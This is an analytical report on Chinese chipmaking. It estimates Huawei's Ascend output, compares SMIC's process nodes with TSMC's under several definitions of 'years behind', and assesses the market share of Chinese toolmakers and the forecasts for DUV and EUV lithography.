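SemiAnalysis's forecast for Chinese HBM looks fairly accurate, since 240,000 chips is just below its range. Its forecast for total output looks less accurate, mainly because Huawei designed the 950PR to use slower memory. The two sets of estimates aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI takes some of its memory production figures from SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI also describes its own estimate of smuggling as highly speculative.

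Reports of Huawei's own plans vary too. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei aimed to make 600,000 910C chips and up to 1.6 million dies across all models in 2026, according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make about 800,000 chips. A later Wall Street Journal report, cited by Epoch AI, gave 1.5 million. Huawei acknowledged at its annual conference in September 2026 that supply could not keep up, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

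The 950 models will be a better test of SMIC than the 910C was, because Epoch AI expects SMIC to supply far more of their dies. Huawei shrank each die to about 400 square millimetres, probably to raise the yield. Under the same assumption about defects, 35% of these smaller dies would work, giving about 50 working dies per wafer instead of 14. The 1.07 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate would need about 3,600 wafers per month, or 6% of the 60,000 that SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to reach in 2026. If SMIC made the dies for even half that many 950s, the total would be more than twice BIS's ceiling for 2025. That would not prove the ceiling wrong, because SMIC has added capacity and each wafer now yields more chips.

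## Measuring how many years behind Chinese chip production is

Estimates of how far China's chip production trails the leaders range from two years to more than ten. Much of that spread comes from people using "years behind" to mean different things. Even the few dates that analysts broadly accept give lags from about four years to nearly nine.

Most comparisons set SMIC against TSMC, the leader in contract chipmaking.

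### Three meanings of "years behind"

The *date gap* is lag in its usual sense.

date gap = date China reached the milestone − date the leader reached it

The date gap is fixed once China has reached the milestone. The *process age* is the number of years since the leader was at China's current level, and it changes constantly.

process age = today's date − date the leader reached China's current milestone

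Putting the two formulas together gives

process age = date gap + time since China reached the milestone

On the day China reaches a milestone, the date gap and the process age are equal. The process age then grows by a year every year until China reaches the next milestone, when it drops.

The *catch-up time* is a forecast of how long China needs to reach today's frontier.

catch-up time = expected date China reaches today's frontier − today's date

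Any estimate of how long China will take to catch up depends on an assumption about its future pace, which can't be derived from historical dates. A catch-up time of five years means that China would reach the leader's current level in five years, but the leader will have advanced by then.

### The same dates, different lags

TSMC announces when each process enters volume production. Its 7 nm process entered volume production in April 2018, according to TSMC's *Celebrating One Billion 7nm Chips* (2020), and TSMC dates its 5 nm process, N5, to the second quarter of 2020. TSMC told its shareholders that products using N6, a denser version of 7 nm, also entered volume production in 2020.

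SMIC calls its comparable processes N+1, N+2 and N+3. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, recall that their firm, SemiAnalysis, reported almost four years earlier, in about mid-2022, that SMIC had started shipping N+1 chips. Shipments therefore began no later than about mid-2022. N+2 appeared in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in August 2023, and N+3 in the Mate 80 series in late 2025.

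| Class of process | TSMC volume production | SMIC chip in a product | Date gap | Process age, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm, counting N+1 | April 2018 | Mid-2022 at the latest | At most 4.3 years | 8.7 years |
| 7 nm, counting N+2 | April 2018 | August 2023 | 5.3 years | 8.7 years |
| N6, counting N+3 | 2020 | Late 2025 | 5 to 6 years | 6 to 7 years |
| 5 nm | Second quarter of 2020 | None yet | About 6.5 years so far | Not applicable |

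Without getting any dates wrong, people can cite a gap of 4.3 years or less to show that China is close behind, or call N+3 a 7 nm process and cite 8.7 years to show that it is far behind.

The estimated lag also depends on when it is measured. In October 2025, SMIC's most advanced publicly known process was N+2, and the process age was 7.5 years. A few weeks later, Huawei began selling products with N+3 chips, and the process age fell to between five and six years. SMIC had been developing N+3 for years, so most of the drop came from a change in what outsiders knew.

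TSMC released N6, a cheaper follow-on to its 7 nm process, in the same year as N5. Judged by release date, a Chinese process that matches N6 therefore seems almost as recent as one that matches N5, even though N6 and N5 differ in density by more than a quarter.

### How outsiders date SMIC's processes

TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* notes that SMIC has not published a roadmap that identifies these processes. Huawei also gives few technical details when it launches a phone. Most of the evidence therefore comes from teardowns, in which a laboratory buys the product, removes the processor, slices it and measures its structures under an electron microscope.

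The best-known case is Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights found that its Kirin 9000s processor measured 107 square millimetres, 2% more than the Kirin 9000 that TSMC had made for Huawei. Identifying features on the chip suggested that SMIC had made it, and the first measurements showed a process more advanced than SMIC's 14 nm. The chip's maker had to be identified because Huawei could in principle have been using leftover chips from TSMC.

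Ahmad and Wagner did the same for the Kirin 9030 in the Mate 80 series and compared it with a budget phone processor that TSMC made on N6. They calculated density with a standard formula that gives 60% of the weight to a simple logic gate and 40% to a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. The result depends mostly on the height of a standard cell (the repeating block from which designers build circuits) and the distance between neighbouring transistor gates.

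| Process | Cell height | Gate spacing | Million transistors per square millimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 252 nm | 63 nm | About 93 |
| TSMC N6 | 240 nm | 57 nm | 107.7 |
| SMIC N+3 | 228 nm | 57 nm | 113.4 |
| Possible SMIC N+4 | 198 nm | 54 nm | 137.8, on par with TSMC N5 |

The N+2 figure is a rough calculation from the two lengths and assumes SMIC used the same layout techniques as in N+3. The last row is Ahmad and Wagner's projection of what SMIC could reach next without EUV.

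The ranking of chipmakers can depend on the measurement used. The finest wires repeat every 32.5 nm on SMIC's N+3 process and every 36 nm on 18A, the process Intel uses for its newest processors. By that measure alone, SMIC would be ahead of Intel. Ahmad and Wagner warn against this reading because Intel carries power on the back of the chip, which allows wider wire spacing on the front. N+3's overall density is 38% below that of the densest version of 18A.

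Laboratories agree that the Kirin 9030 is made with SMIC's N+3 process but describe that process differently. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) calls it "significantly less scaled" than the commercial 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described its performance as approaching the 5 nm class. Rounding that up to "5 nm" gives a date gap of 5.5 years, but SMIC has not reached that milestone. Tom's Hardware places N+3 between 7 nm and 5 nm and doesn't consider it a full generation, which fits the measured densities.

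A phone teardown shows only that SMIC could make the chip by the time the phone went on sale. SMIC started the wafers months earlier and made test chips before that. TSMC's dates mark the start of volume production, so comparing them with phone release dates probably overstates SMIC's lag by several months. Teardown measurements also come from a few cuts through one or two chips, and they can't show which lithography machine printed a layer. Ahmad and Wagner could tell double patterning from quadruple patterning but did not try to identify the light source.

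Chips could become harder to obtain for teardowns. *Huawei Smartphone Uses Chinese Kirin 9030 Chip* mentions that in October 2025 China put TechInsights on its unreliable entity list, which restricts dealings with Chinese organisations. Since then, TechInsights has published two Kirin 9030 teardowns and a full reconstruction of N+3, and Ahmad and Wagner's laboratory now competes with it. The listing has done little damage to this kind of evidence because phones are on open sale, but AI processors are harder to obtain.

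Supply-chain reporting provides some information that examining a chip under a microscope can't, such as which fabs run a process and how much they can make, but readers usually can't check it. For example, Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to the Chinese chipmaker Hua Hong at the government's direction. If so, the date SMIC reached a node will become a less and less reliable indicator of who in China can use it.

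### First chip, steady production or competitive cost

A process passes several milestones between its first working chip and the point where customers would choose it over a rival's. SMIC was shipping its first 7 nm-class chip, made on its N+1 process, by mid-2022 at the latest. High-volume production is harder to date. A reasonable marker is Huawei's flagship phone of August 2023, which was built around N+2. Huawei then used N+2 for two more generations of phone processor, the Kirin 9010 and 9020, which would have been difficult with an unreliable process.

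TSMC produced far more in a similar time. It had made a billion working 7 nm chips by July 2020, 27 months after volume production began. SMIC would need nearly six years to make a billion working phone-sized chips at its estimated end-of-2025 capacity of 45,000 wafers per month, even if every wafer went to phones and 70% of the chips worked.

Competitive yield and cost are the strictest test, but the evidence on them is poor. SMIC does not publish yields, and a teardown can't measure them because phones contain only working processors, which look the same under a microscope whatever the yield. A wafer with room for 450 phone processors would supply 360 at an 80% yield but only 180 at a 40% yield, so each working chip would cost twice as much to make at the lower yield. The 70% yield used in the billion-chip calculation comes from an example by Epoch AI, not from measurements of SMIC's lines.

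The remaining evidence on yield is indirect and mixed. Some signs suggest that the yield is decent. Huawei now uses N+3 well beyond a single showcase product, and by October 2026 the Kirin 9030 was in the standard Mate 90, the cheapest phone in the series. Handing the process to Hua Hong would also make little sense if SMIC could not yet run it reliably. TechInsights refers to N+3's "rapid maturity".

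Ahmad and Wagner judge that N+3 does not match N6 on maturity or cost. SMIC needs two successive rounds of line-doubling to pattern N+3's finest wires, while TSMC needs only one for the more widely spaced wires on N6. Two of the three types of processor core in the Kirin 9030 also failed to hold their rated top speed in tests, possibly because of heat, power limits or an unstable process. This evidence doesn't provide a percentage, but it makes it unlikely that SMIC could sell N+3 chips at TSMC's price for N6 without a subsidy or a captive customer. Huawei is close to being one because US rules cut it off from TSMC.

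If SMIC has not yet reached a competitive cost at 7 nm, its lag behind TSMC on that milestone is still growing. TSMC had clearly reached it by the time it made its billionth 7 nm chip, so the lag would now be more than six years.

SMIC's lack of EUV machines explains less of its lag at 7 nm than people often assume, because TSMC also began 7 nm production with DUV machines. TSMC first used EUV in N7+, which came after its original 7 nm process. SMIC's lag at that node therefore includes the time it needed to learn what TSMC had learned with similar lithography. The comparison changes from 5 nm onward, because TSMC had EUV machines and SMIC does not.

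### Lag in the finished chip

Some analysts compare finished products instead of manufacturing processes, because customers buy chips for their speed and battery life. These comparisons reflect the designers' skill as well as the fab's.

Even for a single chip, the estimated lag depends on the test. Ahmad and Wagner found that the Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as Android flagships from three years earlier. Its fastest core does roughly as much work per clock cycle as a design the British company Arm released in 2021, which put it four years behind at launch. But the main core of Apple's M1, from 2020, is 57% faster at similar power, so by that comparison Huawei was more than five years behind. The gap in efficiency is larger. One of Apple's current low-power cores is 20% faster than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5, giving it more than five times the performance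 per watt.

These comparisons combine the effects of chip design and manufacturing process. Ahmad and Wagner credit Huawei's designers with matching the performance per clock cycle of older high-end cores. They attribute much of the remaining gap to the manufacturing process, which they say needs more voltage to reach a given speed and leaves less room for large cores and caches.

### SMIC's newest process in late 2026

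Huawei's newest phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in September 2026. According to TechNode (2026), Huawei says it raised transistor density by stacking two layers of circuits, without using a new process. Photographs published on 30 September support this. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports that they show two dies of about 121 square millimetres each, one for logic and one for cache memory. A user of the social network X concluded from the images that the logic die was made on the N+3 process and the memory die on the older N+2.

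That reading is much weaker evidence than laboratory measurements, but nothing contradicts it, and it agrees with Huawei's account. A year after N+3 appeared, SMIC probably had no denser process in a product on sale.

Stacking transistors in layers makes the lag harder to measure. Huawei puts the equivalent density of the Kirin 9050 Pro at about 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million for the Kirin 9030 Pro, and compares the gain to three years of ordinary shrinking. This doesn't justify subtracting three years from the lag, because Huawei counts the transistors in both layers against the area of one. Huawei's density scale also differs from the standard one even for an unstacked chip. Its figure for the Kirin 9030 Pro is 37% higher than what Ahmad and Wagner measured for that chip's process.

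The chip also falls short of Huawei's plans for LogicFolding, a technique meant to split a block of logic across layers so that signals travel shorter distances. This first product has one die for logic and another for cache, which looks closer to what AMD has sold for years. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* makes the same comparison.

Users may still benefit from the chip. IT之家 reports that the research firm Bernstein estimates the chip puts Huawei about three years behind Apple, down from four with the previous generation. Bernstein also lists yield and heat as unsolved problems for large-scale production. Only the most expensive Mate 90 models and a tri-fold phone use the chip, which might be due to low yield or to Huawei's pricing. If a 137-square-millimetre chip yields 70%, a 121-square-millimetre one yields about 73% at the same defect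 density, but the chance that two of them both work is only 53%. Huawei can avoid most of that loss by testing the dies before bonding them.

### How long until China reaches today's frontier

TSMC took five to six years to get from N6 to its 2 nm process, N2, which AMD is using for an AI chip in 2026. If SMIC follows the same path from N+3 at the same pace, it will reach N2's level in about 2031, four to five years from now. At half TSMC's pace, catching up would take nine to eleven years, so the same historical dates give very different estimates depending on the assumed pace.

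SMIC took a little over two years to move from N+2 to N+3, which raised density by about 22%. The possible N+4 process that Ahmad and Wagner describe would raise density by about another 22%, matching TSMC's N5. If SMIC again takes a little over two years, N+4 will arrive in early 2028, nearly eight years after N5.

They expect it to take longer. To shrink the cells that far, SMIC would probably have to apply quadruple patterning to more layers, at a higher cost and with less room for error. They also sketch an N+5 with power wiring on the back of the chip and a density of about 164 million transistors per square millimetre, but consider ordinary shrinking increasingly unattractive after that. A forecast that assumes a steady pace is therefore least reliable when it extrapolates furthest. The outlook would change if China built a working EUV machine, or if foreign governments restricted more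 of the tools that SMIC uses for multiple patterning.

Huawei's own forecast looks much better for China. The company aims for the equivalent of 1.4 nm density by 2031, only three years after TSMC's 2028 target for mass-producing 1.4 nm chips, according to Caixin Global (2026). Fortune notes that making such chips in large quantities would defy the industry consensus that mass production at 5 nm and beyond needs EUV.

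The three-year figure also depends on comparing Huawei's stacked chips with TSMC's single layers. Ahmad and Wagner put Huawei's 2031 target at 295 million transistors per square millimetre. When they applied Huawei's counting method to AMD's stacked AI chip, they got 460 million in 2026. If both sides are measured the same way, the leader will pass Huawei's target at least five years before Huawei does, even if Huawei meets its schedule.

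### Memory chips

The lag in memory chips has to be dated separately, because memory makers name their processes differently and compete with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron rather than TSMC. Successive generations of DRAM, for example, are called 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a and so on.

The Mate 80 Pro Max allows an unusually direct comparison because Huawei fitted some units with Samsung memory and others with CXMT memory. Ahmad and Wagner estimated the density of the CXMT chips from X-ray images and found it roughly equal to that of other makers' 1z generation. The Samsung chips they identified in the related Kirin 9030 Pro were from the 1a generation, which is one generation newer and which Samsung has shipped in volume since 2022.

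Since 1z came before 1a, CXMT's process age is more than four years, unless CXMT has begun selling something newer. That may be similar to the lag in logic chips, but CXMT seems to be in a better commercial position than SMIC. Huawei sold the same phone with either company's memory, whereas no phone maker with free access to TSMC is known to have chosen SMIC for its flagship processor. The estimate does not apply to high-bandwidth memory, which also requires stacking the chips, or to flash memory, which makers improve mainly by adding layers.

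### What the published figures measure

In 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, estimated that China was about five years behind in manufacturing and two in design. The manufacturing estimate is close to the 5.3-year date gap at 7 nm. If it was meant as a process age, it was too low even in 2024, because TSMC's 7 nm process was already about six years old.

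Since 2024, SMIC has moved from N+2 to N+3, and TSMC from 3 nm to 2 nm. If N+3 is counted as equal to N6, the process age is still six to seven years, so SMIC has roughly kept pace with TSMC in density. Ahmad and Wagner likewise conclude that China is advancing but not closing the gap. ITIF's estimate of five years therefore remains a fair date gap for the processes SMIC has reached, but the gap at 5 nm is already more than six years.

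ITIF's estimate that China is two years behind in chip design is harder to support from phone processors, where comparisons of finished chips show a lag of three to more than five years. But that lag reflects SMIC's less advanced manufacturing process as well as Huawei's design, and ITIF's estimate covers more than phones.

A Taiwanese official's estimate of ten years or more could be a reasonable figure for the time SMIC needs to reach TSMC's current technology, if SMIC advances at about half TSMC's pace. It is too long to be the age of the process used for SMIC's best chips, because TSMC's 7 nm process is less than nine years old. The estimate also fits a stricter measure, the lag at the node where China has capacity to spare. McGuire's testimony to Congress put that lag at five generations, or ten years at about two years per generation.

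The most recent estimate, five to ten years, is the one reported least faithfully. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip industry leaders admit the country lags five to ten years* attributes the estimate to industry leaders and applies it to AI data centre chips. The article's only source for it is Lee Haiming of Chongqing Xinlian Microelectronics, who spoke on a panel at the trade fair SEMICON China in March 2026. Lee was referring to automotive and data centre chips, and said that China was competitive in consumer chips. Lee's company is building a fab for automotive chips, so the remark is well informed about that business but much weaker evidence about SMIC's most advanced production lines.

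| Published figure | What it most plausibly measures |
|---|---|
| ITIF, 5 years in manufacturing | Date gap at 7 nm |
| ITIF, 2 years in design | Design skill alone, by an unclear milestone |
| Taiwanese official, 10 years or more | Catch-up time at a slow pace, or a milestone of ample capacity |
| Lee, 5 to 10 years | Overall position in automotive and data centre chips |
| Bernstein, about 3 years | Performance of one phone processor against Apple's |
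| Huawei's plan, 3 years | Date gap in 2031, with stacked chips set against single layers |

Years may be the wrong unit for measuring the lag in data centre chips. Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei trails Nvidia in both performance per chip and number of chips, with about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total computing power. They expect large improvements by 2030 but think Huawei is unlikely to catch up, so they don't forecast when it would.

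## Measuring how far behind Chinese toolmakers are

SMIC makes its 7 nm chips mostly with foreign machines, so its progress is weak evidence of how advanced China's own toolmakers are. But if foreign suppliers left, Chinese fabs could make only the chips that domestic tools can produce. Chinese toolmakers and their customers publish few test results, so outsiders estimate the toolmakers' lag from market shares, technical milestones, patents and forecasts.

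### Shares of the world market

In September 2026, Dohmen and Feldgoise updated CSET's market-share figures with data for 2025. By value, Chinese companies sold 12.6% of the world's planarization tools, 10.2% of etch and clean tools, 9.8% of deposition tools and 0.2% of lithography tools. Their largest gains over 2024 were in ion implanters (2.8 percentage points) and deposition tools (2.4 points). They lost share in every major category of assembly, packaging and test tools.

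TechInsights supplements the companies' self-reported revenue with public information and its own modelling. CSET describes market share as a lagging indicator and warns against using it to judge what a particular company can build.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of how far behind Chinese toolmakers are, partly because it doesn't show which node a tool serves. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that Chinese toolmakers sold almost entirely to fabs making older chips. TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025, Chinese authorities required chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from local suppliers. A fab that complies may be buying tools it considers inferior.

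Other distortions make Chinese toolmakers look weaker than they are. Tom's Hardware reports that Charles Shi of Needham sees them undercutting one another on price, and price cuts lower a company's market share in dollars even if it sells as many machines. CSET's data also leave out tools that a conglomerate builds only for its own use, which could exclude some of Huawei's work.

World share also depends on where chipmakers are building fabs. By SEMI's figures, China bought 42% of the world's equipment in 2024 but 36% in 2025, because spending boomed elsewhere. A Chinese toolmaker that sold only at home and kept 20% of the home market would have seen its world share fall from 8.5% to 7.3%. This may partly explain the losses in packaging and test tools, and the gains in deposition probably understate how much market share Chinese companies gained at home.

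If Chinese companies sold all their tools at home, and China bought 36% of every type of tool, their share of China's spending would be

share at home = world share ÷ 0.36

The last column of the table gives Chinese press figures for the same thing, as relayed by TrendForce.

| Tool | World share, 2025 | Implied share at home | Chinese press figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planarization | 12.6% | 35% | None given |
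| Etch and clean | 10.2% | 28% | Over 40% (etch) |
| Deposition | 9.8% | 27% | Over 40% |
| Lithography | 0.2% | 0.5% | 18% |

The two lithography figures cannot both measure spending. China buys no EUV machines, so its share of world lithography purchases may be below 36%. But even if that share were 20%, Chinese toolmakers' implied share of their home lithography market would be only 1%. The 18% figure may count machines regardless of price, including simple ones for packaging.

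Public procurement records also support the lower figure. TrendForce reports that state-backed buyers placed 421 orders for Chinese lithography tools and components in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan ($120 million). That is 1.3% of what China spent on lithography imports that year. The average order was worth about $280,000, far too little for a modern scanner.

Sales rankings are even less reliable. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) cites a Japanese research firm that ranked Naura fifth in the world, the etching specialist AMEC 13th and the lithography company SMEE 20th. Fifth place puts Naura ahead of KLA, which could be right only if China provided at least 80% of KLA's sales, because KLA earned $4.0 billion in China alone and Naura's total revenue was about $5 billion. SMEE's 20th place is hard to reconcile with its 0.2% share of lithography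 unless most of its revenue came from packaging machines, which CSET counts separately.

### Domestic share: 14%, 23% or 35%?

For 2023, the House Select Committee cited a domestic share of 14%. CSIS calculated 9.6% and cited Bernstein's estimate of 15%. The figures for 2025 are much higher. The China Semiconductor Industry Association gives 35%, up from 25% in 2024, according to TrendForce. Deloitte China also gives 35%, according to the South Korean newspaper Financial News (2026).

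Other analysts are more cautious. Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* puts the share at 23.2% in 2025, up from 8% in 2021, and forecasts 39% by 2030. TrendForce's *Three Chinese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly Enter Global Top 20* (2026) reports a range of 20 to 30% from analysts cited by Nikkei.

Deloitte and Yole Group also give the size of the whole market, so we can work out the sales behind each percentage.

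| 2025 | Yole | Deloitte |
|---|---|---|
| China's equipment market | $46.7 billion | $55.9 billion |
| Domestic share | 23.2% | 35% |
| Implied sales by Chinese toolmakers | $10.8 billion | $19.6 billion |
| Implied sales by foreign toolmakers | $35.9 billion | $36.3 billion |

The two sources nearly agree on foreign sales, so they differ almost entirely over what Chinese companies sold. The choice of denominator cannot explain the gap. Dividing Yole's Chinese sales by Deloitte's larger market gives 19%, which is further from 35%. Dividing them by the sum of those sales and Silverado's import total gives 17%.

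CSET's data support Yole's figure of $10.8 billion. That would be 8% of SEMI's world total, which is plausible for Chinese companies that hold 10 to 13% of their best categories and almost none of lithography. Sales of $19.6 billion would be 14.5%, a larger share than Chinese companies hold even in planarization, their strongest category. Tools that Huawei's network builds for itself might explain part of the $8.8 billion difference, but the full amount is more than SemiAnalysis expected the network to spend on foreign tools in 2024.

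The 35% figure is more likely a share of machines than of sales. The research firm Jiwei puts Chinese toolmakers at 23% of sales and 35% of installed tools, which matches the two competing estimates. Both can be true if the average Chinese machine costs about 55% as much as the average foreign one. If Deloitte applied a share of machines to a market measured in dollars, its implied Chinese sales are too high.

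The association's figure probably covers machines that fabs installed during the year, because the Chinese-made share of all machines in Chinese fabs could hardly have risen from 25% to 35% so quickly. If the total number of machines grew by a fifth in 2025, about 85% of the new ones would have had to be Chinese-made.

Chinese toolmakers book sales after delivery, so their 2025 revenue includes machines that fabs received earlier, when the domestic share was lower. This delay may widen the gap between the domestic share measured by number of machines and the share measured by value.

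On this reading, about 9 of the 21 percentage points between 14% and 35% reflect a real rise in Chinese toolmakers' share of spending, and the other 12 come mainly from counting machines instead of money. Starting from CSIS's 9.6% would make the real rise nearly 14 points.

Company revenue is consistent with the lower starting point. Sumability's *China Ramps Up Domestic Chip Equipment Purchases* (2023), a brief news digest, reports that the ten largest Chinese toolmakers had $2.2 billion in revenue in the first half of 2023. Doubling that to approximate the full year, then adding Silverado's figure for 2023 imports to get the total market, gives a domestic share of about 9%, although this leaves out smaller companies.

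Tender data produce much higher figures. According to the same digest, nearly half of Chinese foundries' equipment tenders in 2023 had gone to local suppliers, up from 36% in March and April. If the figure counts awards, a cleaning tool counts as much as a scanner. Chipmakers may also buy their most expensive machines without a public tender. Tender data could explain some earlier claims, though nothing suggests that the 35% for 2025 comes from them. *China doubles localization rate for chipmaking equipment, reportedly over 40%* (Tsai and Hsiao, 2023) relayed a Korean report that the domestic share had already passed 40%. That figure cannot measure the same thing as the association's 25% for 2024.

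### Prototypes and customer trials

Technical milestones are more useful than market share for lithography, where Chinese companies have sold too few machines for their share to reveal much. A new machine has to pass from prototype to customer trial to steady production, and each stage can take years.

SMIC has been testing an immersion DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a company with ties to Huawei, since September 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026). The machine is meant for 28 nm chips. In July 2026, Reuters identified the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna as the producer of China's first immersion machines. Aishengna had taken in teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, according to the single unnamed source in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking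 tools, source says* (2026). The plan was to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

The reports call this mass production, but it involves only five machines. The source expected further testing and considered the machine far from matching ASML's. The Straits Times described deliveries to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT as planned for later in 2026, but a day later DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. Neither reported that the machines were making chips in volume.

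Twenty-five machines could handle SMIC's entire estimated capacity at 7 nm and below if they worked as well as ASML's NXT:1980i, since that capacity would take 12 to 23 scanners under the assumptions used earlier. But a machine that can print 28 nm patterns in one exposure may not be able to align the repeated exposures that 7 nm chips need. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* compares Yuliangsheng's prototype to ASML's machines of about 2007, eight years before the first NXT:1980i model.

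The new machines also depend on foreign parts. TrendForce reports that most components are Chinese but some critical ones come from Japan, and that delays at local suppliers slowed production in 2026. SMEE claims that Chinese companies supply more than 90% of the key components in its own machines for processing wafers, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). This percentage is weak evidence of independence, because a scanner cannot work without its lens or light source, even if every other part is local.

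SMEE's history shows that a prototype can go years without entering commercial use. The company was founded in 2002 and built a 90 nm machine in 2011, but the AI Futures Project found no commercial sales of it since. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics, not industrial engineers, had tested such machines and that no chipmaker dared to use them. If the executive was right, SMIC's willingness to test a Chinese scanner on its own premises is a more meaningful step than another prototype would have been.

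The EUV programme is at a much earlier stage. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a state-run project had completed a prototype early that year. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by the time of the report. It contains parts from older ASML machines and from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, and former ASML employees helped build it. The prototype therefore shows that the team can assemble such a system, but not that Chinese suppliers can make all of its parts.

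Optics may be the hardest part to replace. The German company Zeiss makes ASML's EUV optics in a subsidiary that works only with ASML. The light source is difficult too. Langdao Silex, a Chinese start-up, has shown a prototype that it says is 90% domestic, and promises to commercialise it in three to five years. The prototype's reported performance falls far short of commercial requirements, according to Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

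Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that a Korean company, Esol, could make a similar claim. Esol makes EUV sources for inspection equipment and has printed a pattern with one, but Ahn thinks this matters little for commercial chip production. Other experts Jo quotes see reasons to publicise prototypes early, such as attracting state funding. Secrecy can bias the evidence the other way, since the state-run EUV prototype existed for most of a year before Reuters reported it.

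### What patents can show

Patents show research that has not yet reached a product. The investment bank UBS examined Chinese patents on light sources and lasers for lithography and found a surge in patenting. It judged that China's capabilities were roughly where ASML's had been in 2004, about 15 years before ASML's EUV machines entered mass production, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) and TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*.

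That estimate measures technological age, which is about 22 years in 2026. China may need less time than that to catch up, because its engineers can study what ASML did. For example, ASML tried xenon in its EUV light source before it settled on tin, and China can skip that experiment.

Patents on light sources and lasers also provide little information about the machine's lenses, or about the stage that positions the wafer to within a few nanometres. A company can patent a design it never builds, and a secretive programme may avoid filing patents that reveal its methods. The UBS comparison is still plausible, since ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004 and a Chinese one reached SMIC for testing in 2025. Those dates are better evidence than the patents because they refer to whole machines.

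### Forecasts for immersion DUV and EUV

UBS expects China to reach high-volume production of immersion DUV machines in two to five years, and thinks a Chinese EUV machine is unlikely within a decade. According to The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), Ahn also considers a high-volume EUV machine unlikely within ten years, though China reportedly aims to begin mass production by 2028. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV tools and "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030.

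The AI Futures Project based its forecast on ASML's history:

forecast date = date China reached an early milestone + time ASML or its industry took from there

For immersion DUV, the calculations estimate when Chinese machines that can make 7 nm chips will be in large-scale commercial use. One calculation counts 30 years from Nikon's first DUV research tool in 1988 to TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. Another counts 27 years to 2018 from ASML's first DUV machine in 1991, which used an older krypton fluoride (KrF) light source. SMEE made its first KrF machine in 2011, and adding 27 years gives 2038. Calculations that start from Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype give 2033 to 2036.

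| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | Fully domestic tools by 2030 | "Pre-commercial" tools by 2030 |
| UBS | High-volume production in 2028–2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |
| AI Futures Project | Large-scale use at 7 nm in 2032–2038 | Large-scale use at 5 nm in 2037–2044 |

These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they refer to different milestones. ASML introduced the first immersion machine on its main modern platform in 2009, six years before the 7 nm-capable NXT:1980i. If China's first high-volume machine resembles the 2009 model and later progress takes as long as ASML's did, the UBS forecast implies a 7 nm-capable machine in 2034 to 2037, which is within the AI Futures Project's range. Patel's EUV forecast could also come true without much effect on chip production, because from 2006 to 2019 ASML had EUV machines that could be called pre-commercial.

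We can test the AI Futures Project's method on a milestone that China has already reached. The industry took 16 years to get from Nikon's research tool to ASML's first immersion machine. Adding 16 years to SMEE's founding predicts a Chinese immersion machine in 2018, seven years too early if SMIC's 2025 trial is the milestone. Starting from KrF gives a much closer prediction of 2024, based on the 13 years ASML took to get from its first KrF machine to its first immersion machine. On this evidence, the later end of the range deserves more weight than 2032.

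The method still rests mostly on one company's history, and China's pace could change. The AI Futures Project lists state funding, former ASML employees, stolen trade secrets and AI tools for software and simulation among the factors that could speed up the work. Inexperienced suppliers could slow it down, and so could fabs that prefer ASML's machines when they can buy them. American Affairs (2026) describes rapid localisation of chipmaking equipment as Beijing's top industrial policy priority, so SMEE's slow progress may not continue.

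### How earlier targets and forecasts turned out

CSIS lists several deadlines for chipmaking tools from China's 2015 roadmap for its *Made in China 2025* programme. The table adds two later predictions about Chinese scanners. One is SMEE's plan to deliver a 28 nm machine, which Shilov described in 2023 in *China Increases Localization of Chipmaking Tools, But Still Lags Behind*. The other comes from the Financial Times report on Yuliangsheng.

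| Target or forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap: half of 90 nm lithography machines are Chinese | Before 2020 | Missed; SMEE had no commercial sales of its 90 nm machine |
| Roadmap: 30% of equipment for 20–14 nm is Chinese | Before 2025 | Unclear; the published shares do not separate nodes |
| Roadmap: domestic production of immersion DUV | Before 2025 | Missed by about a year and a half |
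| SMEE: a 28 nm scanner | End of 2023 | No confirmed delivery by then |
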